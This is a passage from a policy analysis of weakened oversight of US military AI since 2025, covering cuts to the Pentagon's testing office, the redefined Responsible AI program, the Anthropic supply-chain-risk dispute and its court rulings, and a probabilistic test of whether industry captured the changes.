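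Competition could help safety a little. A company has good reason to point out a rival's faults, as companies did in the fights over the F-35's engine and the Boeing tankers. But the reforms these companies want go well beyond more competition. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, Sankar praised Hegseth's AI strategy for creating a "Barrier Removal Board," which hears each month from people carrying out AI projects and can overrule internal rules that slow them down. Some of those rules are surely useless, but others may require tests, and the people who want to remove a test are not always the best judges of its value. The primes and their challengers compete for the same budget, but both would benefit if independent testers had less power to delay a sale.

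| Link | AI companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large defense revenue | Partial | Growing fast, but Palantir and Anduril each earn about an eightieth of Lockheed Martin's total |
| Lobbying | Present | Smaller sums than the primes, but more for each dollar of defense sales |
| Campaign money | Present | Rising gifts to members who control Pentagon policy, plus a super PAC |
| Hiring former officials | Present | Palantir, Anduril and OpenAI all do it |
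| Company people in Pentagon posts | Present | Obadal and Stanley, among others, with some recusals |
| Advisory roles | Present | Defense Policy Board, Detachment 201, Project Meridian |
| Jobs in many districts | Partial | Anduril has plants in several states, the labs have almost nothing comparable |
| Dependence on the Pentagon | Partial | High for Anduril, low for most labs |
| Employees who lobby for the contracts | Absent | Many at the labs have petitioned against military uses |
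| Committees that rescue a threatened product | Absent | Congress cut purchases of Microsoft's headset after bad tests |

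## What has happened to checks on military AI since 2025

DOT&E still has its legal powers over weapons testing, but since May 2025 it has had far fewer people to use them. The Pentagon has also redefined responsible AI, and the president has withdrawn safeguards dating from 2024, while Congress has added some new duties. Whether any of these changes amount to capture depends on who brought them about.

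### DOT&E after the cuts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30 and to drop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. The office then had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Military Times reports that Hegseth also gave the office seven days to end its contractor support and abolished all but one of its senior executive posts.

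He justified the cuts by writing that an internal review had found functions that slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops, and he expected to save $300 million a year. In August 2026, members of both armed services committees asked him for the analysis behind that figure in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). A Pentagon report to Congress on how the cuts affected testing had been due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations law, but Congress still did not have it in May.

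By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 authorized civilian positions. The recovery was uneven, according to the figures in GAO's June 2026 audit:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

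The May column adds up to only 89. The other 37 positions were probably in directorates that no longer exist, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Military Times describes the cyber and space units as new, and both have regained staff faster than most of the office. The cyber unit is almost as large as its predecessor, which should help with AI, since an enemy can attack a weapon's software. The land unit, which would probably oversee the Army targeting tool described earlier, has five positions instead of 19.

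DOT&E lost a far larger share of its staff than the Pentagon as a whole. The department's civilian workforce shrank by just over 10 percent in 2025, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim*, while DOT&E's authorized civilian positions were still down 64 percent in January 2026.

The office also oversees fewer programs. Its list had between 237 and 266 programs in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Press accounts disagree about the current number. Breaking Defense reported that the list had 173 programs in May 2025 and that DOT&E then removed 90, which would leave 83, but GAO's slides show that 173 is the number after the removals.

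Part of this fall was routine, because some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others. But DOT&E dropped some programs because it decided they no longer needed oversight, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have decided the same with a full staff. The August letter includes questions about this and about whether the services or defense companies helped choose which programs to remove.

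Even with the shorter list, each position now has more work. There were about two programs for every authorized civilian position before the order and nearly four in January 2026, assuming the list stayed at 173. (These ratios leave out the military officers who also work at DOT&E.)

DOT&E's staff also told GAO that some of them had taken over programs in unfamiliar fields and that the office was short of expertise in electronic warfare. They said they had less access to secure rooms for classified work and, for about two months, no access to the central store of test data, because the order had stopped work by the nonprofit that manages it. The office also lost some of its standing with the services when it lost its senior deputies, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals. The director is trying to restore those jobs at a lower grade.

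The staffing figures support the staff's account of the damage, though people who have just lost most of their colleagues may overstate it. GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls," but it did not confirm a case of a faulty weapon in service. That is only slightly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will also document fewer faults.

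All of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026, according to the August letter. Their removal makes the office's past findings harder for outsiders to check, but it doesn't break the legal requirement that the director give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report.

### A small program gets smaller

The Pentagon's Responsible AI program applies five principles the department adopted in 2020, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. In April 2026, 29 of them were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

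CDAO has very few people to finish them. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten Responsible AI positions at CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO had filled only three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

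Some of the neglect began before Hegseth took office. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and defense agencies coordinate, stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems they thought the council could have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) cites the Air Force, which had trouble learning from others' practices while it built its own oversight system. GAO thinks the council could lapse again because it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets.

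In the summer of 2025 GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Oversight bodies were more common than the risk assessments and requirements they would need to do their job. Nine of the ten had set up an oversight body or started to, but four had not identified the operational risks of their system, and four had no requirements for it that matched the department's own Responsible AI tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know whether anyone would.

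The Air Force respondent complained of having too little information about the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models. The Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the potentially lethal work is done.

GAO warns that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably has more. The survey also took place before the 2026 AI strategy, so its results describe the older system of oversight.

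CDAO also lost rank when Feinberg moved it from reporting directly to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg said the move would unify AI strategy, development and use, and deliver new tools faster. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran CDAO's predecessor, thought it would signal to the force that AI "isn't a priority," according to the Congressional Research Service. His complaint was about the status of AI in general rather than its safety. But an office that needs to question a popular program is better placed to do so if it reports to the deputy secretary than to an official whose main job is to develop technology.

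### What "responsible" now means

Hegseth redefined Responsible AI in the Pentagon's January 9 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), which covers the subject in one paragraph under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." He barred models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from answering truthfully, and models with vendor usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

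Under the 2020 principles, a responsible system was one that people could understand, test for reliability and switch off if it behaved in unintended ways. The new paragraph's two requirements concern a model's politics and its vendor's conditions, so a targeting model could meet both and still mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

The strategy did not repeal the older principles, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as a way to carry them out. But Hegseth told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so it is unclear how much of their older meaning will survive.

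The "any lawful use" clause also removes a check from outside the government. A vendor's usage policy let a company with doubts about its model's reliability refuse certain uses, as Anthropic did, though it was not independent scrutiny in the sense used here because it involved no testing. Under the new clause, the limit is the law, which the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually interpret.

Elsewhere in the strategy, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for an operational test, and made this a primary criterion for choosing models. Under the strategy, CDAO must also measure how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. A widely used tool would do well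 on these measures even if it had barely been tested, as long as nothing had gone wrong.

The new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute, including the ethical principles and CDAO's testing guidance. It can't set aside the bar on full production before operational tests or DOT&E's power to approve test plans for major programs, because both are in statute. The strategy's wording might even allow the board to waive Directive 3000.09, although the directive has its own waiver procedure. The board also adds to the conflicting duties of the under secretary for research and engineering, who set it up.

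Hegseth justified these changes by the need for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In a speech that month, he called barriers such as testing and contracting "operational risks," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In November 2025, he had made the same argument about weapons buying in general, saying he meant to accept more risk in acquisition to reduce the risk in combat.

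This argument has some merit, because a soldier may die for lack of a useful tool, and that death wouldn't appear in a test report. But Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and the balance surely differs from one tool to another. The strategy covers both chatbots for three million employees and AI agents that help with "kill chain execution," meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It is sensible to release an office assistant early and correct it quickly, because its mistakes are usually minor and easy to notice, but mistakes in targeting can kill people and may go undiscovered for months.

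### Contracts that leave the testers behind

Other Transaction agreements can leave testers without the data they need, and annual spending through them grew about tenfold between 2016 and 2024. The rules for commercial products can have the same effect. A company selling something the law classes as commercial generally doesn't have to give the government certified cost and pricing data. For commercial software, the Pentagon also normally accepts the license that other customers get, which seldom includes source code or training data. General-purpose AI models fit this category well because the labs sell them widely.

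This exemption makes sense for laptops, because millions of other buyers have already tested their price and quality. But when the Pentagon buys a commercial AI model and adapts it for targeting, the model's success in the market is evidence only about the abilities that were never in much doubt. No civilian customer has tested whether it can tell a combatant from a farmer in drone footage.

The middle tier is a more direct way around DOT&E, which oversees only about one in seven middle-tier programs. Some DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but GAO did not identify a program that had done so. A program office may choose the middle tier only for its speed, but soldiers would still get a weapon that had not been independently tested.

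The Pentagon is also poorly placed to learn from its own contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases because their policies did not require it. Those lessons could include how to word contract terms on data rights or testing. One program office may never learn how another negotiated good access for its testers.

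The Defense Innovation Unit has also withdrawn the voluntary responsible-AI guidelines behind the worksheets that vendors had filled in selectively. The guidelines were weak, but project teams using them were supposed to consider possible harms, and how they would switch a system off, before building it.

### After a weapon enters service

In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close its offices for preventing civilian harm, including the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress wrote the center into law in 2022, so the Pentagon can't legally abolish it alone, though it can leave the center with few staff and little to do. The offices studied how American strikes came to kill civilians. They did not test AI, but records like theirs are needed to judge whether a targeting tool makes such deaths more or less likely. Developers also need these records to train models to avoid past mistakes.

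In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate anyone. The Pentagon office still has the legal power to audit programs, but whoever runs it now knows how easily a president can remove an inspector general.

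### The 2024 memorandum and the weapons directive

In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on the use of AI in national security. Its accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required agencies to assess and manage the risks of others. On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance and replaced them with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

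The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justifies the new memorandum by blaming the old one for "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single vendors. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

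Trump's memorandum keeps some duties. Agencies must make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test it rigorously. Commanders remain accountable for its lawful use. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard testing methods to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two officials outside the Pentagon should therefore see how it plans to test AI, but the agencies that want the systems will still do the testing, and nothing in the memorandum requires them to show those officials the results.

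The memorandum also has a mixed effect on the safety of models already in use. It requires that no company be able to alter a system substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers, who otherwise can't be sure that the model they tested is the one soldiers have. But it also requires that no company be able to disable a system, so a lab that discovers a dangerous fault in a model the Army is using can warn the Army but must rely on it to act.

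Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, and ordered annual reviews of it after that. The deadline passed on September 3, 2026. No update seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version, including its two senior reviews, apparently still applies. The definitions will matter most in any new version, because they determine which weapons go through those reviews. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a limited update while people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapon" means.

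### What Congress and its auditors have done

Congress has pushed back in several places, including in the fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires the defense secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties and for outside research centers to support it. The members who wrote the August letter think the Pentagon is not complying. The requirement is still an improvement, because Congress now has a standard for judging the budget request.

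According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the same act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many are meant to speed up adoption, but others require standards for how the Pentagon governs its AI. One creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials, whose work includes policy on evaluating AI. The act also requires a framework for assessing AI models. Lawfare points out that the Pentagon will carry this out under a strategy that tolerates much more risk, so the framework may be less cautious than the law suggests.

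Congress also gets more information about autonomous weapons than it did a few years ago. Besides the reports on changes to Directive 3000.09 and on waivers, an earlier act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Before these requirements, the deputy secretary could waive the review and the committees might not hear of it. The reports can expose a bad waiver but can't stop it, because they come after the decision, and they go to committees whose members may want the weapon.

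GAO has been the most active check. Between December 2025 and October 2026, it published audits of weapons testing policy, AI purchases, cuts to DOT&E, and Responsible AI. Most of what outsiders know about the decline of the other checks comes from these audits. The Pentagon cooperated by supplying staffing data and letting officials who criticized the cuts speak to the auditors.

The Pentagon has also accepted most of what GAO recommended. In October 2026 it agreed by email to give the Responsible AI council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. But according to the Office of Senator Warren, as of that August it had not addressed any of the previous December's recommendations on weapons testing, most of which it had accepted at least in part. GAO's older recommendations on the Pentagon's AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO lists March 2027 as the Pentagon's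 target for completing one of them.

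## Does the past pattern predict capture of military AI oversight?

The checks on military AI have weakened since 2025, and the companies that sell it now have many of the political ties that protected older weapons. It is tempting to put these two facts together and forecast capture. Written out, the forecast rests on four premises:

1. AI companies now have the ties that define an iron triangle.
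2. Such ties tend to weaken independent safety scrutiny.
3. Suppliers want weaker scrutiny.
4. No opposing force is strong enough to prevent it.

If all four premises are true, we should expect the companies to capture oversight of military AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gives some reason to doubt the third premise, which people rarely argue for because it seems so obvious.

### Ties and their effects

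The first premise is partly true. AI companies have most of the political ties, but no committee has yet rescued an AI product that was in trouble. A company with friends in the secretary's office might not need a committee's help, but only for as long as those friendships last.

In most of the documented disputes over weapons testing, an impatient military service wanted less testing, so the history supports only a modest version of the second premise. Defenders of the premise can answer that secrecy hides the conversations that would prove them right, and that contractors did influence some tests by controlling the data. Industry ties therefore probably give an impatient service more allies. But if impatience is the main reason testing is weakened, military AI could escape scrutiny, as the forecast predicts, without any company having captured its oversight.

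### What suppliers ask for

A company can lose orders over a bad test result, which is the simple argument for the third premise. In public, though, companies have mostly asked for faster buying. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Palantir's Shyam Sankar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with Other Transaction agreements. That year, the Software in Defense Coalition complained in a letter to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department was not making full use of them. Hegseth later made them a default. Both requests were for quicker contracts with fewer disclosures, not for fewer testers.

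Some suppliers may want scrutiny. A hard test helps the company with the better product, and a lab that sells mainly to civilians could damage its reputation if its model contributes to killing the wrong people. In its dispute with the government, Anthropic wanted limits on its own product and the government wanted to remove them.

### Anthropic's two limits

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's military terms allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic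 couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter or shut off a model once the military had installed it.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make the model available "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Over the next three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch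 to another supplier.

Michael said on a podcast that he worried about losing the software in the middle of a fight, as reported by Ma (2026) in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the troops had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the company might one day cut the military off. Claude was then the only AI model authorized for classified work, and he said the Pentagon's leaders suddenly realized that they had no alternative.

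On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of certain government purchases, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

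Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defense. Michael gave the formal justification afterward, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

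### The rivals' agreements

OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), OpenAI said the contract ruled out using its technology for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds much like what Anthropic had wanted. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "human responsibility for the use of force," a phrase close to existing Pentagon policy, which does not ban fully autonomous weapons.

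OpenAI also relied on safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It said its models would run only on cloud networks, not on computers in the field, and that its own security-cleared staff would work alongside the government's. A cloud system is easier to cut off if something goes wrong. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI may have more practical control than Anthropic ever had.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, in addition to one with Google. More than 600 Google employees had asked their chief executive not to sign, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Google's contract gives the company no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making." Michael had said in March that he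 wanted every company on the same terms because he needed a backup. The agreements are mostly secret, so outsiders can't check whether the terms are the same or how many of OpenAI's safeguards survived.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In August Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. Congress wrote the first statute for an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it argued mainly that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them. She added that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier.

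Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Congress defined the risk in that statute to include acts that "manipulate" a system. The majority held that a company can do this without a bad motive, and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The judges also rejected the free speech claim. They thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unsettled contract could make it unreliable in operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deception, not with "a contractor's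 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

The two courts' definitions of risk may differ only because the statutes do. Their disagreement about retaliation is more serious, since both were applying the same Constitution to the same events. Both rulings remain in effect. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

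Neither court had to decide whether Claude is safe enough for any particular weapon. The Pentagon and the cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before the military uses it, without Anthropic's supervision. The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might deliver a deliberately "poisoned" update. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If evaluators could miss a poisoned update, they could also miss an accidental fault in a model from OpenAI or Google, which is a good argument for stronger independent testing of every supplier's models.

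### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that elected government, not a company, makes the rules for the military. This argument is serious because voters can replace a president but not Amodei, and a company's principles may change with its owners. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but if it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on, commanders can't be sure of having that tool.

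Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in military operations, citing a December meeting at which, he said, the company's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement." If so, the two limits would have done little to restrict the department, although a buyer can reasonably refuse a condition on principle.

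Many of the critics agree that companies should not be making these decisions. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. The practical reason, according to a commentary in Lawfare, is that if one company holds firm, the government will buy from another. OpenAI's announcement came the same day as Anthropic's exclusion. The commentary argues that only legislation will still bind the military after a change of supplier or president.

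The main disagreement is over whether existing law is enough. A promise to use AI only lawfully is a strong limit if the law is detailed. But Congress has mostly imposed reporting duties and governance structures. It has set no substantive rules on which uses of AI the military may pursue, so "all lawful uses" permits a great deal.

Contracts can still do some good. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments can use purchasing to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements while a system is still being designed. That depends on the buyer wanting those requirements, and outsiders can't check whether a secret contract includes them.

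### A buyer that dominates its suppliers

Capture theory predicts that suppliers will shape the rules in their favor, but in this case the buyer changed the terms for the whole industry within a few months and punished the one company that refused. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. *AI policy's new power center* (Axios, 2026) describes the Pentagon as "turning procurement into policy", since its contract requirements can spread well beyond the military.

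A follower of Stigler might answer that companies in the same industry can have competing interests. Anthropic's rivals gained from its exclusion, and Stigler thought that keeping out competitors was often worth more to companies than cash. But the rivals did not behave as if they had arranged it. OpenAI said it disagreed with the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer its own terms to every lab. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. Companies can lobby privately for what they oppose in public, but nobody has produced evidence that the rivals did so here.

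The Pentagon's power also has limits. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the president banned it. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear in October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They also point out that the military mostly rents its AI. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform developed with public money, and the military has limited ability to inspect the models and data behind systems like it. So although the Pentagon got its way on how it may use AI, the suppliers kept much of the information that testers need.

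The third premise therefore needs rewriting. Suppliers want different things, and the Pentagon chooses among them. Since February 2026, any company that tells the Pentagon its model is too unreliable for some task, and writes that into its terms, has to consider what happened to Anthropic. In a brief to the court in California, 38 people who work in AI said they feared the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Companies may keep quiet about faults because the Pentagon prefers it, which would weaken scrutiny even if no company had captured the Pentagon.

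Anthropic's refusal shows that a supplier may accept heavy losses to restrict how the military uses its product, but it leaves open whether the same supplier would welcome an independent report on that product's failures. Anthropic was asking for limits on use, not for outside testers with the power to report to Congress.

### Forces on the other side

Taken literally, the fourth premise is false. Congress cut purchases of Microsoft's headset after bad tests, so an opposing force has been strong enough at least once. DOT&E still has the legal power to approve test plans for major programs, and a federal court has ruled against the president and the defense secretary over a supplier of military AI.

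But these forces work slowly, and often only after a visible failure. A headset that causes nausea is easy to notice, but a model in a classified system may misjudge one target in a thousand for years before anyone notices. The courts protected a company's rights, and only because it could afford to sue. Employee protests did not stop the classified-network agreements. Congress can also weaken oversight as well as strengthen it. Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* criticized the 2025 defense bill because it would have rolled back some testing requirements and cost disclosures.

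A more defensible premise is that no opposing force has acted reliably without a scandal. This still implies a real danger of weak oversight, but the original argument was for something more specific.

### Testing the loss of checks

A claim that capture has already happened should meet Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard. The first part, an account of the public interest that others can challenge, is fairly easy to supply. Congress has required independent, realistic testing of major weapons, and one can reasonably argue that this testing benefits the public. Evidence that testing delays cause more deaths than the testing prevents would refute that argument.

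The evidence on the second part is mixed. Fewer testers, more flexible contracts and a board that can waive internal rules all suit companies that want to sell quickly. But a policy written by the industry would probably not include the "any lawful use" clause, which took away a power that suppliers had, or the rule in Trump's June memorandum that stops them from altering or disabling a system as they please.

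The third part, action by companies that plausibly caused the change, is almost entirely missing. AI companies campaigned for speed and looser contracts and got both, but no public evidence shows that any of them asked Hegseth to cut DOT&E, supplied the list of programs the office dropped, or drafted the new definition of responsible AI. Others had been trying to shrink the office since the 1990s, before Palantir or Anduril existed.

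The simplest of three rival explanations is political direction. Hegseth himself signed the AI strategy and the order to cut DOT&E, and he has publicly defended both as ways to move faster. This explanation fits the timing and the mixed pattern well, because a secretary who wants speed and control would remove both testers and vendor restrictions. It doesn't rule out capture, since companies may have helped form his views.

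General workforce cuts explain part of the loss. The Pentagon shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, and GAO found that it had not consistently analyzed the effects, according to Defense One. The lack of a published analysis behind the cut to DOT&E is therefore less suspicious than it would be if the Pentagon had routinely analyzed its other cuts. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the AI strategy, argues that as the number of officials who buy weapons falls, fewer people are left to judge when a waiver is wise. But general cuts can't account for most of DOT&E's loss, which was proportionally much larger and followed an order directed at that office alone.

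Competition with China could explain the emphasis on speed, because fear of falling behind is widespread in Washington and would lead an honest official to accept more risk. It explains the loss of testers less well. A government that expects to fight China needs weapons that work, and might well hire more testers to finish each test faster. The effect of competition is also hard to separate from industry influence, because Sankar and others have used China as their main argument for deregulation.

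Political direction is the best single explanation on the current evidence. General cuts and fear of China probably made Hegseth's decisions easier, and companies may have encouraged them.

### How much the evidence should change a forecast

A worked example shows why the cuts by themselves are poor evidence of capture. Suppose we start with a 40 percent probability that companies have captured the oversight of military AI. This is roughly the result of giving each of the four premises an 80 percent chance and treating them as independent (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The number is only illustrative, because the premises are not independent and capture could also come about in some other way.

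Now suppose that cuts to oversight had a 60 percent chance of happening if there was capture and a 50 percent chance if there wasn't, because this administration was cutting so much anyway. The updated probability is

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.54 ≈ 0.44.

The news that alarmed so many people should move the forecast by only about four percentage points. Proof that companies had drafted the change should move it much more. Suppose investigators would find such proof 30 percent of the time if there was capture and 5 percent of the time if there wasn't. The second figure is above zero because officials sometimes borrow a company's wording for something they had already decided to do.

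| Evidence | Chance if captured | Chance if not | Probability of capture afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 0.40 |
| Oversight is cut | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Then investigators prove that companies drafted the change | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Or a full investigation finds no such proof | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

The last row applies only if somebody has looked for evidence of drafting. Finding none lowers the probability much less than proof would raise it, because companies can influence a decision without leaving a draft behind. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 20 percent would reach 23 percent after the cuts and 64 percent after proof of drafting. All these figures are invented, but the ratio between the two chances in each row matters most, and for the cuts it is close to one.

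Even 0.83 would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company's draft shows that the company acted and what it wanted, but investigators would still need to show that Hegseth would have acted substantially differently without the draft.

### Records that would supply the proof

Michael's emails with Amodei are an example of such records, and they became public because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its file. It is hard to see who could bring a similar suit over DOT&E's staffing, so the records would more likely come from a congressional subpoena, the inspector general or a Freedom of Information Act request.

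The most useful records would be the earlier drafts of the May 2025 order, with the names of everyone who commented on them, and the internal review Hegseth based it on. Next would be messages and calendars from his office and the deputy secretary's in the preceding months. For DOT&E's shorter list, investigators would want to know who proposed removing each program. For the Barrier Removal Board, they would want to see each waiver request and know who first asked for it, since a program manager may be passing on a supplier's complaint. Lobbying reports are public but much less useful, because they list the subjects a company raised but seldom what it requested.

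### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Some evidence will arrive without a subpoena. The explanations disagree about what several coming decisions will look like:

| By when | What to check | Would favor capture | Would favor another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2027 | Findings of Project Meridian | They call for weaker testing and for weapons much like those SpaceX and Anduril sell, and Hegseth adopts them | They keep independent testing, or he ignores the parts that help the two companies |
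| March 31, 2027 | DOT&E's funding in the next budget request | Other offices recover, but DOT&E stays near 45 civilian positions after companies lobby on the subject | Staff recovers with the rest of the department (general cuts), or grows to speed up tests of AI and drones (China) |
| June 5, 2027 | A new version of Directive 3000.09 | New exemptions match particular companies' products and their written comments | It eases approval for every supplier and adds duties on them (political direction) |
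| December 31, 2027 | The Barrier Removal Board's waivers of testing rules | Most began with requests from suppliers | Most began with military commands or Hegseth's office |
| January 31, 2030 | DOT&E's staff a year into the next presidency | It stays low although the new secretary tries to rebuild it | It rises to 90 or more civilian positions under a secretary who wants it to (political direction) |

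None of these would settle the question alone. The Meridian result is the weakest test because Hegseth chose the directors and may already agree with them. The directive could reveal more if the Pentagon publishes the comments it received, and much less if it doesn't.

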